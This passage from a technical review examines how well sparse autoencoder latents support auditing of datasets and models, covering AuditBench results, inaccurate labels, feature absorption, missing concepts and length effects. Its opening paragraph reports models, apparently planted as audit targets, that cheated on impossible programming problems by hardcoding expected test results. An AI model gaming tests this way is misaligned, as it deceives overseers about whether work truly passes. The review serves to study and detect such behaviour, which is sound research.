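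Sometimes the agent had the right evidence and didn't use it. One group of models cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The SAE results included a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They also found that agents underused good tools, and that noisy tools led agents away from strategies that would have worked. Testing only the SAE's output would miss these failures.

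The comparison wasn't entirely equal. The 25,000-token limit didn't count the tools' output, and the most successful tools could have a second language model write 100 prompts at a time and run the target on all of them. The SAE tool returned the same list every time, so the agent couldn't try it on a text of its own. Wrong guesses weren't penalized, so the success rates don't reflect false alarms.

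More importantly, nobody used the SAE to search the training data. That data is public, so researchers could adapt the benchmark to test this. For each model trained on conversations, 3,000 of the 6,000 transcripts demonstrate the hidden behaviour. Researchers could mix a few of these into a large collection of ordinary conversations and compare how quickly they find the pattern with latents, with semantic search and with a language model.

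AuditBench also contained a dataset problem that nobody had planted. A language model scanned 11,060 transcripts of the agent's investigations for side effects and found that in about 20% of them, the target went on to write the user's reply after its own answer. This was caused by a bug in the data for one of the two methods of training against confessions, where about one in nine training pairs had a user's message instead of an answer as the text to imitate. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. The bug would have been a good test case for latents if someone had compared methods on the data before it became known.

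### Behaviours that nobody planted

Success with planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs and two other tools that read activations, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games. They had an AI agent look for odd behaviour in answers to real users' prompts, then edit each prompt to find out what caused the behaviour.

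Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers.

In the main test, another language model read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. When given the SAE, it could choose up to 32 tokens at a time and see the labels of the 15 strongest latents on each. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either of the two target models. Karvonen and colleagues also tried two other predictor models and an overnight search for better prompts and settings, but these didn't help either.

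The tools usually described both the edited concept and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. This limits their use for explaining behaviour more than for finding it. The predictor was given the behaviour and possible cause to consider, so the experiment doesn't show whether latents would have helped to find them.

When there is no answer key, researchers can confirm a finding by editing prompts, as Jiang and colleagues also did with Tulu-3. Researchers can test an alternative method's hypotheses the same way.

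### People using a tool

SAEfarer, the tool for examining text classifiers, has been tested only in the small pilot study mentioned earlier. Kerrigan and colleagues recruited five PhD students who all researched interpretability and already knew about SAEs. The students had a tutorial and some practice, then explored the news classifier and discussed the tool in an interview.

The students generally found the rankings of latents by prediction and error helpful. They also wanted to examine several latents together and search for latents by the words that activate them. Some doubted the quality of the SAE, partly because they couldn't reproduce a latent's behaviour. A latent could fire on a phrase in an article but not when a student typed in the same phrase, because its activation also depended on the surrounding text.

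This feedback can help improve the tool. But the study had no planted errors and no comparison group, so it provides no evidence that people find more problems with SAEfarer than without it.

*ExCritique* (2026) compares a visual tool for evaluating AI-generated explanations with a baseline tool. The visual tool doesn't use SAEs, but a discovery tool could be tested in a similar way. The reported statistics suggest there were 16 participants, who had ten minutes per task. They identified an average of 2.44 potential issues using the visual tool and 1.69 using the baseline. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.04 to 1.47, so the true benefit could be almost nothing. A tool could also raise the number of potential issues by making people more suspicious. A study of SAEfarer could avoid this problem by deliberately mislabeling some of the news articles and counting correct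 and incorrect reports separately.

### General scores for SAE quality

Someone choosing an SAE for a dataset search might look at its benchmark scores. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, applied eight kinds of score to more than 200 SAEs:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model works when reconstructions replace its activations |
| Automated interpretability | How well labels predict when latents fire |
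| Sparse probing | How well one or a few latents detect a given concept |
| Feature absorption | How often a latent fails to fire because a narrower latent has taken over |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering related facts |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of one subject only |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether switching off latents removes a known bias from a classifier |
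| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether switching off one class's latents leaves probes for other classes unharmed |

None of these is a discovery task. In most of them, the researcher supplies the concept, so they cover only concepts with reliable labels. Loss recovered and automated interpretability avoid this restriction but don't show whether a dictionary has a latent for a particular flaw. For example, an SAE could do well on both and still have no latent for Croatian.

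Some of the scores aren't reliable even for their intended purpose. Chanin (2026) audited six of the suite's evaluations in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. One test used artificial activations built from 16,384 known concepts, so that Chanin could calculate an SAE's true quality. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations and built a perfect one from the known concepts. At its usual setting, spurious correlation removal gave the perfect SAE a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the score involved switching off 500 latents, better SAEs tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.64).

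On a real language model, the scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, measured with 500 latents switched off, fell during training, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends using neither. This is unfortunate for work on dataset problems, because spurious correlation removal, which is based on SHIFT, is the score most closely related to shortcuts.

Chanin also compared four very similar SAE designs, training each from three random starting points. Only 7 of 34 metrics clearly distinguished differences between the designs from random variation, and four of those measured reconstruction. The most reliable metric apart from reconstruction was the version of sparse probing based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 classification tasks. It can show that a dictionary represents familiar concepts poorly, which would be a reason not to use that dictionary.

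Researchers could also use artificial activations to test discovery directly. They could make one known concept slightly more common in one of two collections, rank the latents by the difference in firing frequency, and check where the matching latent ranks. Repeating this with rarer concepts and smaller differences would show how small a difference a given dictionary can detect at each level of rarity.

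## When do latents mislead?

Even a good dictionary can mislead an auditor who doesn't check its tags and labels. Testing thousands of latents at once produces false alarms by chance, but most other errors are systematic, so collecting more documents or holding some out won't remove them.

### Labels that don't fit

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked 200 random latents by hand. The latents came from an SAE in Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's collection for its Gemma 3 models, and the labels came from Neuronpedia. For 155 of the latents (77.5%), the texts with the strongest activations had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, 23 had an accurate label and 22 had an inaccurate one, so only 11.5% of the latents had both a coherent pattern and an accurate label. The SAE has about 262,000 latents and works on Gemma 3 27B's activations. The Diplomacy study used an SAE of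 the same size on the same model.

Some sets of labels are better than this. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) checked some latents from a smaller Gemma Scope 2 dictionary and found that the labels mostly fitted the strongest examples. But these latents weren't a random sample, because all of them had fired on the same content in both English and Russian, which a latent with no coherent pattern would rarely do.

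A latent can also mislead when it detects a concept accurately but has the wrong label. In the study of 113 classification tasks, one latent detected Italian topics with an AUC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Perhaps the examples given to the labelling model contained Italian surnames in citations. Kantamneni and colleagues could spot the error because they knew what the task was about. Someone using this latent to compare two unlabelled collections might have wrongly reported that one cites more scientists.

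Ranking latents by frequency doesn't use the labels, so a wrong label does little harm if someone reads the documents before naming the finding. Searching for documents by concept is riskier because it picks latents by their labels, so a search for Italy would miss this latent. When Jiang and colleagues relabelled their whole dictionary using general text and chatbot conversations, search improved on collections similar to those texts. New labels probably help most when they are based on the documents under study.

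Meng and colleagues filtered out latents with bad labels. A language model scored how consistent each latent's examples were and how specific its label was. They kept a latent only if it scored well on both and its label fitted at least 87.5% of the examples. The 50 surviving labels they inspected were generally sound. An auditor should rank the latents before applying such a filter, because a latent with no clear pattern in general text may have one in the dataset under study.

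### Clear labels from random networks

A label can predict a latent's activations well even if the reader model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, and on copies with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). They labelled 100 latents from each SAE and tested the labels by fuzzing. For the larger models, labels from the random copies often scored about as well as labels from the trained models. In a control where each word got a new random vector every time it appeared, the labels did little better than guessing.

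A random network still processes the same word in much the same way each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word. Latents from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens. In the trained models, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, which suggests more abstract concepts. In the protein study, too, only simple latents remained when the researchers shuffled the model's weights.

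A latent that fires on one word is a bigger problem for research on how models work than for a data audit, because it still correctly tags the documents that contain the word. But a word count would do the same with almost no compute, so it makes sense to run one alongside the SAE and see which findings it misses.

Training the SAE itself may also matter less than expected. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept parts of SAEs at or near random values and trained the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for detecting given concepts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. In one version, each decoder column could still turn about 37 degrees from its random starting direction, which left considerable room for learning. Even so, the small gaps show that a high interpretability score is weak evidence that a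 dictionary has learned the right concepts.

### Latents that miss other forms of a concept

A latent can be narrower than its label suggests, even if the label is accurate. For example, the "living room" latent doesn't fire on the French phrase for "living room", so a concept may be present even when its latent doesn't fire.

Karne studied this problem with Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. A program can convert one script into the other without changing a word. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and selected latents that fired at the end of both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation. The latents also had to have a label about content. The table shows how often they failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence, at an early and a late layer of Gemma 3 27B:

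| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian, original translation | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

An "Olympic athletes" latent fired on three versions of a sentence about a Polish skier, but not on the one in Serbian Cyrillic. Karne acknowledges that selecting latents that fire on English and Russian makes Serbian look worse than it should. That selection can't explain the gap between the two Serbian scripts. Karne thinks the gap may exist because Serbian Cyrillic is rare in training data.

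Suppose a concept occurs in 20% of the documents in each of two collections, one English and one Serbian Cyrillic. At the miss rates for layer 53, the latent would fire in 18.5% of the English documents and 13.1% of the Serbian ones. This false difference would exceed the 3-point cutoff that Jiang and colleagues used, and it would reappear in held-out documents. The true error might be smaller, since Karne looked only at the last token and a whole document gives the latent more chances to fire.

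Differences in wording can also make latents misleading. Rewording an English sentence left only about three-quarters of its active latents unchanged, based on an average Jaccard index of 0.63 between the latents active before and after. An auditor comparing formal and informal texts could therefore mistake a difference in style for one in subject.

The simplest precaution is to compare documents within one language, or to translate them all into one language before tagging. To check a single finding, one can translate or reword some of the documents in which the latent fires and see whether it still fires. Karne suggests writing labels from examples in several languages, which might make the labels more accurate but wouldn't make the latents fire on text they miss.

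### Absorption

A general latent can also fail to fire on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific latent fires on them instead. *A is for Absorption*, by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), calls this feature absorption and attributes it to the pressure for sparsity.

Take the word "short", which starts with S. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as a direction $s$ and the word "short" as a direction $w$, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The activation for "short" is then

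$$x = s + w$$

The natural solution is to use one latent for each direction, both with a value of 1, which adds 2 to the L1 penalty (before multiplying by $\lambda$). But an SAE can get an equally good reconstruction from a single latent with the direction $(s + w)/\sqrt{2}$ and a value of $\sqrt{2}$, which adds only about 1.41. The S latent must then stay at zero on "short". It can do so if its encoder uses the direction $s - w$, which gives 1 on other words that start with S but 1 − 1 = 0 on "short".

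A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but it has a similar incentive, because using one latent instead of two leaves room for another.

Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial activations built from four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned all four perfectly. When a specific concept occurred only together with a more general one, the latent for the general concept stopped firing whenever the specific one was present.

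The researchers found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B. A latent that detected words starting with S had a respectable F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for that specific word fired instead. Switching off the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's ability to tell that the word starts with S, so this latent was carrying that information instead. Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones.

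Absorption can seriously distort an audit. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 documents in each of two collections mention dogs, and that the only dogs mentioned are poodles in 20 of those documents in collection A and 120 in collection B. If a poodle latent has absorbed those cases, the dog latent fires in 180 documents in A but only 80 in B. The auditor sees a difference of 10 percentage points in how often the collections mention dogs, when they differ only in which breeds they mention.

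A search for pairs of latents can also mislead. Every poodle is a dog, but the latents for "poodle" and "dog" might almost never fire together in short texts.

Counting the documents where at least one of the related latents fires would solve the problem in this example, since the total is 200 for both collections. Finding the related latents is harder. One way is to have an LLM judge look for documents that mention dogs but where the dog latent doesn't fire, and then check which latents do fire on those documents.

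Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary is not enough to prevent absorption, but more recent results are somewhat more encouraging. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on whole-text embeddings. As the dictionaries grew, the latent for text starting with "a" got worse, as latents for narrower prefixes such as "ab" took over, and then improved. The decline disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use more latents at a time. On average, the two largest sizes were best at recovering both general and specific concepts. These results may not carry over to token-level latents, since the embeddings represent whole texts.

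### Concepts that the dictionary lacks

An auditor gets no warning when a dictionary has no latent for a concept. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from the study of Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but even the dictionary of 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing from the latents, because leaving them out adds little to the reconstruction error. If two concepts are equally strong when present, but one occurs on 1 in 100 tokens and the other on 1 in 100,000, ignoring the first adds a thousand times as much error as ignoring the second.

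An SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss most of the concepts in them. Korznikov and colleagues showed this with artificial activations built from 3,200 known concepts, some much rarer than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all among the most common. The test was probably harder than one on real activations, since each artificial activation combined about 20 concepts in only 100 numbers.

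Whether an SAE has a latent for a concept also depends on its training data. O'Neill and colleagues mention earlier work in which SAEs trained on general text had no latents for a chatbot's refusals, while SAEs trained on conversations did. A supplier can also remove latents after training, as Goodfire did with many of those for harmful content. So before searching for a known type of problem, it helps to add a few examples of it to the dataset and check whether any latent responds to them.

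### Are specialised SAEs better?

O'Neill and colleagues propose training SAEs on text from a single field. They trained SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers and compared them with general SAEs from the original Gemma Scope collection. The medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more of the variation in activations. Their latents included ones for taste sensations and infectious mononucleosis, while the examples from a general SAE included latents for the word "often" and forms of "get".

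Those general latents had excellent labels, with F1 scores of 0.98 and 0.99. But a fidelity score only measures whether a label is right, so a latent can score highly without being useful for the task.

The comparison is a limited guide to auditing. About 94% of the examples came from one collection of medical entrance exam questions, so the latents may suit exam questions better than hospital notes. O'Neill and colleagues also didn't use either kind of SAE to look for dataset problems. A medical SAE could miss material that doesn't belong in a medical dataset, such as computer code or advertisements, if its training data contained too little of that material. Using a specialised SAE alongside a general one therefore seems best.

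### Different dictionaries from similar training

The medical SAEs had only about 49 million tokens to learn from, and the latents an SAE learns seem to depend on how much data it gets. In October 2026, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with ones trained on 500 million. They paired the latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as reproduced if it got the same partner both times and both cosines were above 0.7. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

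| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million tokens reconstructed almost as well as those trained on 500 million. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct equally well while containing largely different latents.

The true overlap between independently trained SAEs may be even lower. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latent has the same number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random values. Earlier work they cite found that SAEs trained on the same data from different starting values learn substantially different latents.

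Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, whose paper also appeared in October 2026, offer a more optimistic explanation. They assume that every activation is a combination of a few concepts from a fixed set, which they call atomic features. A small dictionary can't hold all of them, so different dictionaries will differ, but they should agree on the most common ones. If we number the concepts from most to least common, and $p_i$ is the share of texts that contain concept $i$, a well-trained dictionary with $m$ latents is guaranteed to recover the concept if

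$$p_i \ge C\,T(m), \qquad T(m) = \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

$T(m)$ is the combined frequency of all concepts beyond the $m$ most common. It shrinks as the dictionary grows, so rarer concepts meet the condition. The proof shows that a suitable constant $C$ exists but not how large it is, so an auditor can't use the formula to tell which concepts a given dictionary contains. The proof also requires a suitable level of sparsity and concepts that don't always occur together.

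The theory predicts that many latents in a small SAE will reappear in larger ones. In the experiments, about 70% of the latents in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger SAEs. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of latents matched, compared with at most 15% of PCA directions. More common latents were also more likely to have matches, as the theory predicts.

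These results are compatible with those of Ghosh and colleagues, who studied token-level SAEs with less training data. Both sets of results are consistent with the idea that SAEs learn common concepts fairly reliably and rare ones much less reliably. However, the matches don't prove that atomic features exist, because SAEs could agree on common patterns for other reasons.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), the latents that reappeared across training runs accounted for most of the reconstruction. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. They can still be worth checking, because a dataset problem can be a rare surface pattern, such as a stray phrase in a few hundred answers.

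Like poor accuracy, instability is more likely to make an auditor miss a real problem than report a false one. To miss fewer, the auditor can repeat the search with a second SAE and compare the written hypotheses rather than the latents' index numbers. If both SAEs read the same layer, the reader model has to process the documents only once. Gerasimov and colleagues combined latents from several training runs into one SAE, which made the dictionary more stable without worsening reconstruction.

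### Long documents

Taking each latent's maximum over all tokens gives long documents more tags. Some of these are correct, since a longer text usually covers more subjects, but others come from stray activations. If a latent fires by mistake on a share $q$ of tokens, and these mistakes are independent, the chance that a document of $n$ tokens gets the tag is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If a latent fires by mistake once per 5,000 tokens on average, it will do so at least once in about 2% of 100-token documents and 33% of 2,000-token documents. Comparing answers of these two lengths would therefore show a difference of 31 percentage points even if the concept appeared in neither group. The 2,048-token limit in Jiang and colleagues' study still allows a difference this large.

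Mixing short and long documents also creates false links between latents. Suppose half the documents have 100 tokens and half have 2,000, and two unrelated latents each fire by mistake at this rate. Both tend to fire in the long documents, so they occur together almost 80% more often than expected from their overall frequencies. Their NPMI is about 0.20, well below the cutoff of 0.6 that Jiang and colleagues used in one setting, but a search with a lower cutoff could return many such pairs.

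An LLM judge can reject stray activations, but longer answers are still more likely to contain a concept and be correctly tagged with it. For example, if newer chatbots write longer answers, more of their answers will mention a trade-off, even if they mention trade-offs no more often per page.

Requiring a latent to fire on at least two tokens reduces the mistakes. In the example, this lowers the false-tag rate for long documents from 33% to about 6%, but it also discards concepts that a document mentions only once. For most comparisons, it is better to divide the documents into pieces of equal length and count the share of pieces with each tag. The reader model should process each whole document before it is divided, because an activation depends on the text before it. Pieces of the same document tend to resemble each other, so a significance test should treat the document, not the piece,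 as the unit.
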